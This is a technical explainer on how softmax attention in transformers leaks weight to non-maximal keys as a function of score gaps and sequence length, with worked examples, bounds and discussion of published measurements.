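# Attention Leaked to Non-Maximal Keys by Softmax, as a Function of Score Gap and Sequence Length

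## What a selecting attention head computes and where its weight leaks

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another. Each head takes a weighted average over the tokens it can attend to, and a function called softmax computes the weights from the tokens' scores. Softmax gives every one of these tokens some weight, even in heads that researchers often describe as picking out a single token, such as the previous word, a matching name or the largest number in a list. The leak is the total weight on all tokens other than the one with the highest score. Its size depends on how far that score is above the others and on how many other tokens there are.

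### From queries and keys to an output

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer and built attention from three vectors per token. The head multiplies a token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine the attention weights, and values are what the head passes on.

Take one position and its query q. For every key k_j that the position can see, the head computes the dot product of q and k_j (multiply matching entries, add up the results) and divides by the square root of d, the number of entries in each vector:

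s_j = (q · k_j) / √d

This number is the score of key j. Many papers call it an attention logit, which is different from an output logit, the model's score for a possible answer. The dot product is divided by √d because vectors with more entries tend to produce larger dot products. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores push softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish and training stalls.

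Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

The sum in the denominator runs over all visible keys. Finally the head averages the value vectors with these weights, and the result is the head output:

o = Σ_j a_j v_j

A language model that writes from left to right must not attend to later positions, so the network masks them by setting their scores to minus infinity before softmax. The exponential of minus infinity counts as 0, so those keys get no weight.

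### Three tokens in numbers

Suppose the sequence is 3, 7, 6 and the head should output the largest number. Queries and keys have four entries, so √d is 2. The last position has the query (2, 0, 0, 0), and a token with number t has the key (t, 1, 0, 0) and the value t. The dot product is 2t, and dividing it by √d gives each token a score equal to its number.

| Token | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Weight × value |
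|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.0132 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 7 | 1096.63 | 0.7214 | 5.05 |
| 6 | 6 | 403.43 | 0.2654 | 1.59 |
| Sum | | 1520.15 | 1 | 6.68 |

The head favours the right token and still outputs 6.68 where the answer is 7.

The key with the highest score for a given query is the winner, here the 7, and every other visible key is a competitor. A competitor's gap, written Δ, is the winner's score minus its own, so the 6 has a gap of 1 and the 3 has a gap of 4. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula by the exponential of the winner's score leaves a formula that depends only on the gaps. The winner's weight becomes 1/(1 + S), where the competitor sum S is the sum of exp(−Δ) over all competitors. In the example, S is 0.3679 + 0.0183 = 0.3862.

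The leaked mass, ε, is the total attention weight on keys that score below the maximum. With a unique winner, ε = S/(1 + S), where S is the sum of exp(score − maximum score) over the other keys. In this example ε is 0.2786. The key with score 6 receives 95% of the leaked mass and the key with score 3 receives the other 5%, although the head should select neither.

Leaked mass, ε, is defined relative to the top-scoring key, which may not be the key the analyst intended. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) bounds the attention mass that falls outside a chosen set of target keys. This mass equals ε when the targets are exactly the keys with the top score. If the head ranks the wrong token first, ε can be tiny while nearly all the attention goes to that token, so interpreting a small leak also requires checking the ranking.

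### Only score differences matter

Adding the same constant to all of a query's scores doesn't change its softmax weights. Changing the query in the example to (2, 6, 0, 0) adds 6 to each dot product and 3 to each score, giving scores of 6, 10 and 9. This multiplies every exponential and the denominator by the same factor, about 20, so the weights stay the same.

Real heads often add such constants, because a query with large entries tends to produce high dot products with every key. Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, removes them by subtracting from each score the average over the keys that the query can see. The centred scores produce the same attention weights and sum to zero for each query, so Lee describes a zero-sum competition among visible positions. In one head of LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small language model, reading a passage of Dickens, the centred score averaged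 about 6.1 for the first token of the text and about 1.5 for the token at the query's own position. At a gap of 4.6, a competitor gets about one hundredth of the winner's weight. The first token in that head is an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of weight whatever the text is about, so the highest-scoring token in a trained head may have little to do with the text's content.

Multiplying all scores by an inverse temperature β before softmax also multiplies every gap by β. (Papers that write a temperature τ or θ divide the scores by it, so β is 1/τ or 1/θ.) In the example, raising β from 1 to 2 cuts the leaked mass from 0.279 to 0.119, and raising it to 5 cuts the leaked mass to 0.0067. The leaked mass approaches zero as β goes to infinity, provided that one key scores higher than all the others.

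### Why the leak is never exactly zero

At any finite β, softmax gives every visible key a positive weight, because the exponential of a finite number is positive. The highest-scoring key therefore gets a weight below 1 unless it is the only visible key, and the remaining weight leaks to the other keys.

That is true in exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) uses this rounding in a construction. If the softmax routine subtracts the highest score first and every other score is at least 256 lower, the other keys' exponentials are too small for the number format and underflow to 0. The head then outputs the highest-scoring key's value exactly, at any sequence length, provided the format can represent that value. The paper states explicitly that the argument does not apply to softmax in exact real arithmetic.

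Existing measurements suggest that trained heads don't get anywhere near such gaps. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two of Google's Gemma models and recorded the difference between the highest and lowest scores in each head. The largest difference in any head was 32.74, and the averages were below 6. Even at 32.74, the lowest-scoring key gets about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the highest-scoring key's weight, far above the smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format, around 10⁻⁴⁵. One file and two models are thin evidence for heads in general, but an appeal to rounding for a particular head still needs evidence that its gaps are large enough.

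### Hard attention and the max-finding head

Hard attention is the idealised version, in which the head puts all its weight on the highest-scoring key. Its variants differ only in how they handle ties. One picks the leftmost top key, another picks the rightmost, and a third divides the weight equally among the tied keys. All three output 7 for the three tokens above.

Theorists like hard attention because it is easier to reason about. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) attributes the difficulty with softmax to its exponentials, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) likewise replaces softmax with a hard rule "for theoretical considerations". Returning to softmax requires extra conditions. In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) give a general result that needs a temperature that depends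 on the smallest gap between the top score and the rest. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) proves that its constructed model gives the right symbol under hard attention, but extends the conclusion to softmax only for inputs up to a certain length. The length is limited because of the leak, since every additional key adds a term to S.

A max-finding head, like the three-token head above, is the simplest example of a head that should select. Its scores rise with a token's value, so it attends most to the largest token, and its value vectors carry a copy of whatever it attends to. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) also found such heads in small transformers they had trained to name the largest of four integers. In these heads, a token gets about 3.44 times as much attention as a token one step lower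 in value.

People speak of such heads as if they selected one token exactly, partly because the heads look that way. Veličković and colleagues observe that the heads interpretability researchers have found always appear sharp on inputs like those in training. In their own experiment, they trained a model with a single attention head to predict a feature of the largest item in a set, using sets of at most 16 items. The head focused cleanly on the maximum in sets of that size. But when they repeatedly doubled the number of items without changing the distribution of values, the weights eventually drifted towards an even spread.

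The leak also doesn't show in the final answer. Accuracy can stay perfect while more than a quarter of the weight is on the wrong tokens, because a model that has to output an integer only needs to rank the right one first. An attention output of 6.68, for example, is closer to 7 than to any other integer.

A short description of a head can be useful even if it is slightly inaccurate. *Weights to Code* (2026), a method for extracting programs from a specially designed transformer, sorts heads by default into those that look a fixed distance away and those that pick the extreme value within a window. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) studied ordinary language models. They had a language model write Python programs that reproduce heads' attention patterns from the text alone, then replaced 25% of the heads in three models with these programs. Perplexity,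 a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16% on average. That is a good result for replacing a learned computation with readable code, but the models still predicted text less well. Some of the increase will come from programs that attend to the wrong positions, so it can't be used to measure leakage.

### Freezing the pattern

If a head always selects one known token, an analyst can replace its attention weights with constants, 1 for that token and 0 for the rest. This reduces the head to a linear map from the token's vector to the head output. The real head gives that token a weight of only 1 − ε and divides the remaining ε among the other tokens, so ε is the share of the output that the approximation gets wrong.

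The usual form of this technique comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They imagine running the model twice, recording the attention weights on the first run and holding them fixed on the second, which makes the output logits of their simplified, attention-only models a linear function of the tokens. This form differs in that the recorded weights include the leak, so the frozen head is exact on that prompt. Errors arise when the analyst rounds the recorded weights to 1 and 0 or uses them on a different prompt.

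Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, call freezing a standard approach and accept that it leaves out why a head attends where it does. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, report that for many prompts this omission makes the resulting diagrams of the model's computation useless, and that explaining one position's weight may require knowing why the head did not attend to the others. Likewise, the score gap can shrink because the top key's score fell or because another key's score rose.

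### What to collect before calculating

Four things are enough for one head and one query.

- The scores of all visible keys, after the division by √d. Each query has its own winner and its own gaps, so an average over queries will not do. If only the attention weights are available, the gaps are still recoverable, because a competitor's gap is the natural logarithm of the winner's weight divided by the competitor's. In the example ln(0.7214/0.2654) gives back the gap of 1.
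- The number of visible keys. In a left-to-right model the tenth position sees ten, itself included, and any start-of-text marker counts as one of them.
- The value vectors. The 6 in the example drags the output down by 0.27 and the 3 by only 0.05, but weight for weight the 3 does four times the damage, since its value lies four times as far from 7.
- A rule for which answer counts as right. Rounded to the nearest integer, 6.68 passes; if the next layer needs the maximum to within 0.1, the same head fails.

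## Calculating the leak from one gap and the number of competitors

When a single key has the highest score, the leak ε = S/(1 + S) depends only on the competitor sum S. Each competitor adds exp(−Δ) to S. Solving for S gives S = ε/(1 − ε), so a leak of 1% corresponds to S ≈ 0.0101 and a leak of one half to S = 1.

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, use the same quantity on a logarithmic scale. They take the target's score and subtract the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other scores. When the target is the winner, the result is −ln S, which is also the log-odds of its attention weight. They count a lookup as successful if the target's weight reaches a threshold τ, which happens exactly when −ln S is at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)). For the sequence 3, 7, 6, S was 0.3862, so −ln S is 0.95. That meets a threshold of 50%, which requires 0,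 but not one of 90%, which requires 2.20.

### Every competitor at the same gap

Suppose that all n − 1 competitors have the same gap Δ. This happens, for instance, when they are copies of one token and the head ignores position. Then S = (n − 1)·exp(−Δ). Since S/(1 + S) equals 1/(1 + 1/S), and 1/S equals exp(Δ)/(n − 1), the leak is

ε = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ − ln(n − 1)))

As the gap grows, the leak falls along an S-shaped curve and reaches one half at Δ = ln(n − 1). In the example head, a 6 has a gap of 1 to the 7, so the leak reaches one half at e ≈ 2.7 competitors, and three 6s together get more attention than the 7.

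Doubling the number of competitors moves the curve to the right by ln 2, about 0.69, so the gap must grow by that much to keep the leak from rising. When the leak is small, it nearly equals S, so cutting it by a factor of ten requires increasing the gap by about 2.3 at any sequence length.

| Visible keys (n) | Leak at Δ = 5 | Gap at which half leaks | Gap that keeps the leak at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
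| 16 | 9.2% | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| 128 | 46% | 4.8 | 9.4 |
| 1,024 | 87% | 6.9 | 11.5 |
| 4,096 | 96.5% | 8.3 | 12.9 |
| 16,384 | 99.1% | 9.7 | 14.3 |
| 131,072 | 99.9% | 11.8 | 16.4 |

With a gap of 5, the top-scoring key gets 148 times as much attention as any single competitor, but only 13% of the total when there are 1,024 keys. The gap needed to hold the leak at 1% grows slowly with sequence length. It increases by only 7.0 when the length grows about a thousandfold, from 16 keys to 16,384.

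The formula closely fits at least one set of measurements, though they come from a softmax gate rather than an ordinary attention head. The gate in *Topology Hub Optimal Transport* (2026) divides spare capacity among source tokens, some relevant and the rest filler. If the relevant tokens keep a constant margin over the filler, their combined share is 1/(1 + αL), where L is the length and α is a constant set by the margin and the number of relevant tokens. The measured share was 99.2% at a length of 128, which gives an α of about 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. With that α, the formula gives shares of 66% at a length of 8,192 and 5.7% at 262,144, compared with measured shares of 67.3% and 6.6%. A single margin therefore accounts for almost all of the decline over a 2,000-fold range of lengths. Accuracy on the task fell from 98% to 3.5% over the same range.

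The formula matches language models more roughly. Bansal and colleagues hid one faulty entry in a log of bank transactions and measured the share of attention that the model Qwen3-4B gave to the relevant tokens. That share fell from 0.46 at 512 tokens to 0.04 at 9,560. The odds dropped 20-fold while the length grew 19-fold, which is about what a constant gap would produce. In a second task, finding a bug in a code repository, the odds dropped 13-fold while the context grew 20-fold. Both results are averages over every layer and head, but the formula is for one head, so the agreement is only weak evidence for the formula.

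### Bounds from a count and from the smallest gap

Computing S for competitors at different gaps takes the full list of scores. Two lemmas from the same paper get by with much less.

The score-dilution lemma needs only a count of close competitors. If at least m competitors have gaps of Δ or less, then

winner's weight ≤ 1 / (1 + m·exp(−Δ))

This holds because each of those m competitors contributes at least exp(−Δ) to S, and the others contribute a positive amount. So S is at least m·exp(−Δ). The winner's weight, 1/(1 + S), falls as S rises.

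The logarithmic-margin lemma works in the other direction and needs only the smallest gap. With T visible keys, if every competitor's gap is at least

ln((T − 1)(1 − ε)/ε)

then the winner's weight is at least 1 − ε. Call the smallest gap γ. None of the T − 1 competitors contributes more than exp(−γ), so S is at most (T − 1)·exp(−γ). If γ reaches the stated value, S is at most ε/(1 − ε), and then 1/(1 + S) is at least 1 − ε.

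The sequence 3, 7, 6, with gaps of 4 and 1, illustrates both lemmas. One competitor lies within a gap of 1, so the first lemma caps the winner's weight at 73.1%. The smallest gap is 1 and there are two competitors, so the second lemma guarantees at least 57.6%. The true weight is 72.1%. The cap is tight because the closest competitor supplies nearly all of S. The guarantee is loose because it treats the 3 as if it were another 6.

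Bansal and colleagues describe the second lemma as requiring the gap to grow with the logarithm of the context length to keep the target's weight from vanishing. Whether this is true depends on the competitors' gaps. If all T − 1 competitors are at the smallest gap, S equals (T − 1)·exp(−γ), and any gap smaller than the lemma requires leaks more than ε. The condition is then necessary as well as sufficient. It is also necessary to guarantee the bound from the smallest gap alone, since all the competitors might be at that gap, which is the paper's worst case.

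For a particular input, however, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. With 16,384 keys, one competitor at a gap of 5 and the other 16,382 at a gap of 20, the leak is 0.7%, even though the smallest gap is far below the lemma's threshold of 14.3 for guaranteeing a leak of at most 1%.

Any input whose leak is at most ε must meet two weaker conditions. Each term is at most S, so every competitor needs a gap of at least ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 4.6 for a leak of 1% at any length. Each of the T − 1 terms is also at least exp(−largest gap), so the largest gap must be at least ln((T − 1)(1 − ε)/ε). At 16,384 keys, the leak is at most 1% if every gap is at least 14.3, and more than 1% if every gap is below 14.3.

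The first lemma depends on the number of close competitors, which can grow faster than the text. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a small language model to name the document in its context that best answers a query. When they enlarged the collection from 500 documents to 10,000, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The ratio of its contribution to that of all other documents fell about 350-fold, whereas a constant gap and 20 times as many documents would suggest a drop of roughly 20-fold.

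Part of the excess comes from how they built the collections. The full one holds 24 lookalikes for each query, documents that an embedding model had ranked as similar to it. The small one consists of the right answers to all 400 queries plus 100 documents drawn at random from the remaining 9,600, so it contains on average a quarter of one lookalike per query. The number of close competitors therefore grew about 96-fold. The right document's own score also fell as the collection grew, which reduced its gap to every competitor. (These contributions are lengths of output vectors and not attention weights, so the comparison is only rough.)

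### Bounded scores force the weights apart

As a sequence gets longer, a head can keep its leak from growing only if its score gaps grow too. If its scores stay within a fixed range, the gaps can't grow past that range, so every key's weight must shrink. Veličković and colleagues call this dispersion and prove it in two steps.

The dispersion lemma concerns a single softmax. Let δ be the spread, the difference between the highest and the lowest score, and suppose that it stays below a constant however many keys there are. Then for each of the n keys, at inverse temperature β,

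exp(−βδ)/n ≤ weight ≤ exp(βδ)/n

The upper bound comes from giving the key the highest possible score and replacing every term in the denominator with the lowest possible one. The numerator is then exp(β·highest), the denominator is n·exp(β·lowest), and their ratio is exp(βδ)/n. Swapping highest and lowest gives the lower bound. With β and δ fixed, both bounds are constants divided by n, so every weight is of order 1/n. The largest weight is at most a constant factor, exp(βδ), times the 1/n that an even split would give.

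The score-dilution lemma leads to a slightly better cap on the winner's weight than exp(βδ)/n. All n − 1 competitors have scores within δ of the winner's, so the winner's weight is at most 1/(1 + (n − 1)·exp(−βδ)). This cap never exceeds 1, whereas exp(βδ)/n exceeds 1 for short inputs and is useless there.

That version is also the older one. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) derives it for scores between −A and A, so the spread is at most 2A, and uses it to show that changing one early symbol alters a transformer's final activation by an amount of order 1/n. If the task is to decide whether the number of 1s so far is even, changing a single symbol flips the answer, so predictions drift towards chance as the input gets longer. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) gives the same cap under the name "leaky soft attention",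 with A replaced by a bound computed from the query and key matrices.

The lemma does not establish that a transformer's scores are bounded, and longer inputs might push the vectors further out as each layer transforms them again. Veličković and colleagues' theorem shows that the scores stay bounded in a transformer with fixed weights, a finite vocabulary, continuous feedforward layers (the layers that process each token separately) and softmax attention over all tokens. In such a network, for any positive temperature and any threshold t, every attention weight in every head falls below t once the input is long enough. The proof tracks the vectors through the network.

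1. A finite vocabulary supplies finitely many input vectors. They fit inside a closed, bounded region, and the region doesn't depend on the length.
2. A continuous feedforward layer maps a closed, bounded region to another closed, bounded region.
3. An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, with weights that sum to 1. An average can't lie outside the smallest convex region around the vectors that went into it, so the outputs stay bounded too, at any length.
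4. After a fixed number of layers the queries and keys are therefore still bounded, and so are their dot products. The spread has a ceiling δ that depends on the network's weights and not on n. By the lemma, every attention weight is below t as soon as n exceeds exp(βδ)/t.

The theorem gives no useful estimate of when this happens, because exp(βδ) can be extremely large. According to the 2019 paper's discussion of its own limits, one can build a transformer for any maximum length that handles every shorter input perfectly. The theorem also doesn't give a separate rate for each layer. If every token attends to every other and the network has no residual connections, which carry a token's own vector past the attention layer, full dispersion in one layer makes all the output vectors identical, so the spread is zero in every later layer. Most transformers have residual connections, and with them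 a later layer can widen the spread again.

A dispersed head can still produce a correct output. If the value matrix maps the irrelevant tokens to zero, the attention weight on them shrinks the head's output but doesn't change its direction. *Exposing Attention Glitches* makes this point about its own lemma.

### Ways out of the theorem

Each assumption in the theorem is a place where a designer can escape it, usually at some cost.

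- The temperature has to be positive and fixed. Zero temperature is hard attention, which never disperses, but large transformers tend not to train well with it, and switching an already trained head to it does damage wherever the wrong key has the top score. The temperature can also fall as the input grows. Gollapudi and colleagues multiply the scores by s·ln N for N documents, which turns the equal-gap weight into 1/(1 + N^(1 − sΔ)). This no longer tends to zero once sΔ reaches 1. (Veličković and colleagues' own remedy, an adaptive temperature, delays dispersion without escaping it.)
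- The head has to attend to every token. If it sees only a window, or if another mechanism removes most keys beforehand, n stops growing. A gate that assigns exact zeros to filler has the same effect, and *Topology Hub Optimal Transport* treats it as sufficient when the margin is bounded.
- The weights have to come from softmax. Linear, sigmoid and stick-breaking attention don't force all keys to share a fixed total in this way, though Veličković and colleagues warn that ranking items becomes harder. They are doubtful about subtracting one softmax from another, since each may already have dispersed.
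- The inputs have to come from a finite set. The proof really needs only that they stay bounded, so position codes within a fixed range don't help, while codes that grow with the position can break it.
- The feedforward layers have to be continuous. A layer with a jump in it could turn a tiny difference into a large one, but such layers are hard to train at scale.
- The network's weights have to stay the same at every length. Theoretical constructions often violate this on purpose: the one in *Exposing Attention Glitches* has a scale factor of order T·log T for inputs of length T. Bansal and colleagues do it in practice by updating the query matrices for each input.

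### What the Gemma spreads allow

On the previous section's code file of about 4,000 tokens, the spreads of Gemma 2B's heads ranged from 2.28 to 14.78, with an average of 5.69 and a standard deviation of 2.05. Gemma 7B's ranged from 0.09 to 32.74, with an average of 5.82 and a standard deviation of 2.61. The table uses the tighter cap, 1/(1 + (n − 1)·exp(−δ)).

| Head | Spread | Most that one of 4,000 keys can get | Length at which the cap reaches one half |
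|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, narrowest | 2.28 | 0.24% | 11 keys |
| Gemma 2B, average | 5.69 | 6.9% | about 300 keys |
| Gemma 2B, widest | 14.78 | 99.8% | 2.6 million keys |
| Gemma 7B, narrowest | 0.09 | 0.03% | 2 keys |
| Gemma 7B, average | 5.82 | 7.8% | about 340 keys |
| Gemma 7B, widest | 32.74 | practically 100% | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ keys |

A head with the average spread can't select a single key out of 4,000, whatever its individual scores are. The simpler cap, exp(δ)/n, gives nearly the same answer for Gemma 2B, 7.4%. For the widest head in that model, it gives 656, which is no constraint because an attention weight can't exceed 1. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out that head putting nearly all its attention on one key at this length.

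The average spread also understates how sharply the heads as a group can focus, because the cap grows exponentially with the spread. At a spread of 7.74, one standard deviation above Gemma 2B's average, the cap is 36%. The number of visible keys matters just as much. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last positions have all 4,000 keys visible. At the average spread, a query with 100 visible keys could give one of them 75% of its attention.

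These figures can't be reliably extrapolated to much longer texts, because the theorem's δ is an upper bound over all possible inputs, while the spreads were measured on one file. A longer or different file may contain keys with more extreme scores, which would give the same head a larger spread and a higher cap. The last column assumes that the head's spread stays fixed, so it is not a forecast for Gemma.

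Veličković and colleagues use the network's weights to prove an upper bound on the spread that holds for all inputs. The spread is at most twice the product of the largest singular values of the query and key matrices (the most that each matrix can stretch a vector), the length of the vector that goes into the query, and the length of the longest vector that goes into a key. A sharper head therefore needs matrices with larger singular values or longer input vectors. They suggest that training might keep spreads modest because mislabelled examples discourage very large weights, and because the gradient that would push the other scores lower shrinks once a head is sharp.

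### The spread is not the gap

The spread is the largest gap, measured from the highest-scoring key to the lowest-scoring one. The keys with the smallest gaps usually cause most of the leak. Using the spread as the gap in the equal-gap formula treats every competitor as if it had the lowest score, so the result is the smallest leak possible for that spread.

The real leak can be far larger. Two heads can have the same spread of 14.78 over 4,000 keys but leak very different amounts, so reporting only the spread would hide the difference. If all the competitors are at a gap of 14.78, the top key gets 99.8% of the attention. If only one competitor is at that gap and the remaining 3,998 are at a gap of 2, the top key gets 0.18%.

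Measured gaps vary enough to change the leak substantially. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured scores in the heads of Llama-3.1-8B that retrieve information from the context, using inputs of 128,000 tokens. The passage with the answer scored about 7 to 10 higher than passages of repeated filler text, but only about 2 to 3 higher than passages on the same topic that lacked the answer. A single key with 128,000 competitors would keep 15% of the attention if the gap were 10, but about 0.01% if it were 2.5. The paper averages scores over whole passages, so the gap to the closest single key may be even smaller than 2 to 3, because a passage with a low average can still contain one token that scores nearly as high as the top key.

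A published spread therefore gives only a lower bound on how much a head leaks. Showing that a head leaks little requires the smallest gap or, better, the whole list of scores.

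## Adding up competitors at different gaps

In real heads, the competitors lie at many different gaps. S is still easy to compute from the full list of scores, but a list of thousands of scores doesn't show which competitors matter or how the leak will change with β and length. Counting the competitors by gap makes both easier to see.

### Counting keys by gap

*A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) defines the gap-counting function N(t) as the number of keys whose score lies within t of the highest score. The winner has a gap of zero, so if it is unique, N(t) starts at 1, rises by one at each competitor's gap and ends at n. For the scores 3, 7, 6, the competitors' gaps are 4 and 1, so N(t) is 1 when t is below 1, 2 when t is at least 1 but below 4, and 3 when t is 4 or more.

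The leak depends on nothing but β and N(t). Let Z be the sum of exp(−β·gap) over all keys. The winner contributes 1, so Z = 1 + S, the winner's weight is 1/Z, and

ε = 1 − 1/Z

To bring in N(t), write each term of Z as an integral. For a key with gap g, exp(−βg) equals β times the integral of exp(−βt) from t = g to infinity. At any particular t, the keys that contribute are the ones with gaps of at most t, and there are N(t) of them. Adding up the terms gives

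Z = β ∫ exp(−βt) N(t) dt, for t from 0 to infinity

At β = 1 the example gives 1·(1 − e⁻¹) + 2·(e⁻¹ − e⁻⁴) + 3·e⁻⁴ = 1.3862, which equals 1 + S for the earlier S of 0.3862.

Inside the integral, N(t) grows with t while exp(−βt) shrinks, and the leak depends on which changes faster. At β = 1, ten competitors at a gap of 3 add 0.50 to S. A thousand more at a gap of 7 would add 0.91 and cause most of the leak. At a gap of 9, the same thousand would add only 0.12.

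### A bound from a single number

Hayase and Karakida summarise the whole curve with one number, Λ, which they call the upper-tail accumulation scale. It is the smallest number for which N(t) ≤ exp(Λt) at every positive t. Since N(t) changes only at the competitors' gaps, Λ is the largest value of (ln N(u))/u over those gaps u. With the gaps sorted from smallest to largest, this is the largest of ln 2 divided by the first gap, ln 3 divided by the second, and so on. In the example, these values are (ln 2)/1 = 0.693 and (ln 3)/4 = 0.275, so Λ is 0.693.

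Replacing N(t) with exp(Λt) in the integral gives, for β above Λ,

Z ≤ β ∫ exp(−(β − Λ)t) dt = β/(β − Λ)

Then 1/Z is at least 1 − Λ/β, and so

ε ≤ Λ/β

The bound is valid but often very loose. In the three-token example, it is 69% at β = 1, where the true leak is 28%, and 14% at β = 5, where the true leak is 0.67%. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/β, while the true leak eventually shrinks exponentially.

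Equal gaps are an even harder test of the bound. With 1,024 keys and every competitor at a gap of 11.5, N(t) jumps from 1 to 1,024 at t = 11.5, so Λ = ln(1,024)/11.5 = 0.60. At β = 1 the bound is 60%, but the true leak is 1%. The bound is loose because it integrates exp(0.60t) instead of N(t), which amounts to counting a second key at a gap of 1.15, a third at 1.82 and so on, although no competitor is that close. A different set of 1,024 scores, with the k-th key at a gap of ln k/Λ, would have the same Λ and leak 53%. Therefore no formula that uses only Λ, β and n can guarantee a leak below 53% here, and a tighter bound needs more information about N(t).

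Scores from a trained model are less extreme. Hayase and Karakida took 45,467 rows of scores from Alibaba's language model Qwen-7B-Chat, where a row is one query's scores in one head, and set β to various multiples of each row's own Λ. At β = Λ, the winner's median weight was between 0.40 and 0.45. At 1.5Λ, it was about 0.63, so the median leak was about 37%, while the bound allows 67%. At 4Λ, the median leak was about 4%, while the bound allows 25%.

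Below Λ the same number gives a lower bound on the leak. Let u be a gap at which ln N(u)/u reaches its maximum Λ. The N(u) keys within that gap each contribute at least exp(−βu) to Z, and N(u) equals exp(Λu), so

ε ≥ 1 − exp(−(Λ − β)u)

One typical Qwen row had 32,768 keys, a Λ of 4.22 and a u of 0.33. So four keys were within 0.33 of the top score, and at β = 1 those keys alone cause a leak of at least 65%.

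Together, the two bounds make Λ a threshold for β. Hayase and Karakida prove that as sequences get longer, the leak vanishes if β grows faster than Λ, and the difference between the two largest weights vanishes if β grows more slowly than Λ. They make no assumption about where the scores come from, but they exclude exact ties, for which Λ is infinite. Exact ties made up 7% to 9% of the Qwen rows. Near-ties also make Λ large. A single competitor at a gap of 0.01 makes Λ at least 69, even if all the others have gaps so large that they get almost no weight.

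For large leaks, a more informative estimate uses E, the maximum of ln N(t) − βt over t. Z is at least exp(E) and at most exp(E)·(1 + ln n). The upper bound holds because the k-th closest key, counting the winner as the first, contributes at most exp(E)/k, and the sum of 1/k up to n is at most 1 + ln n. For 1,024 keys with every competitor at a gap of 5, these bounds put the leak between 85.5% and 98.2%, and the true figure is 87.3%.

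### When new keys resemble the old ones

Predicting the leak for a longer text requires an assumption about how N(t) grows. The simplest assumption is that new competitors have the same mix of gaps as the old ones. Then r, the average of exp(−gap) over the competitors, stays constant, S equals (n − 1)·r, and the equal-gap formula applies with an effective gap of −ln r. In the sequence 3, 7, 6, the effective gap is 1.64, below the average gap of 2.5, because the closer competitor contributes most of r.

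Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, measured how well this describes a trained head. They trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to copy the token K places before the last one, using sequences of 8 to 16 tokens, and tested it on sequences of up to 48. The head used rotary position codes, which make the positional part of a score depend only on the distance between query and key. It therefore kept attending most to the correct token at every length tested, but its weight on that token fell as the sequence grew.

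They fitted the target's weight at length L with 1/(α + c(L − 1)). If r were constant, c would equal r and α would be 1. The last three columns below are calculated from their fitted constants.

| Copying distance K | α | c | R² of the fit | Effective gap | Target's weight at length 48 | Length at which half leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.0220 | 0.914 | 3.8 | 54% | about 55 |
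| 2 | 1.06 | 0.0067 | 0.926 | 5.0 | 73% | about 140 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.0096 | 0.943 | 4.6 | 69% | about 105 |

The fit is good but not exact. For K = 1 it implies a weight above 1 at lengths of 9 or less, which is impossible, so r can't have been constant over the whole range. The lengths in the last column are extrapolated beyond the longest test sequence. Singh and colleagues also calculated the guarantee from the smallest gap alone and found it valid but loose.

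### Gaussian competitors

Sometimes we know only the average and spread of the competitors' scores. Suppose N competitors have scores drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, β is 1, and the target's score is m. Then m is the target's margin over the average competitor, so the target's gap to the closest competitor is smaller.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) derives a minimum margin from the strongest competitor. If the target needs a share ρ of the attention, no competitor may score above b = m + ln((1 − ρ)/ρ), which equals m when the share is one half. All N competitors stay below b with probability Φ(b/σ)^N, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If b is fixed, this probability tends to zero as N grows. To prevent this, the margin m must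 grow like σ√(2 ln N), which is roughly the highest of N competitor scores.

A target can score higher than every competitor and still get almost no attention, because the others add up. The average of exp(score) over a normal distribution with mean 0 is exp(σ²/2), so N competitors contribute about N·exp(σ²/2) to the softmax denominator. The target contributes exp(m). The two are equal, and half the attention leaks, when

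m = ln N + σ²/2

For a leak of 1%, the margin has to be 4.6 higher.

With 10,000 competitors and σ = 1, the target needs a margin of 4.3 to match the strongest competitor and 9.7 to match the sum of all of them. At a margin of 4.3, S is about 225 and the target gets 0.4% of the attention, so matching the strongest competitor is necessary but not sufficient. Ghaffari and colleagues mention the growing denominator as a second, cumulative way to fail, but their theorem does not include it. Including it makes the required margin larger and makes it grow faster with the number of competitors. Going from 10,000 to a million competitors raises the necessary margin by 1.0 and the sufficient one by 4.6.

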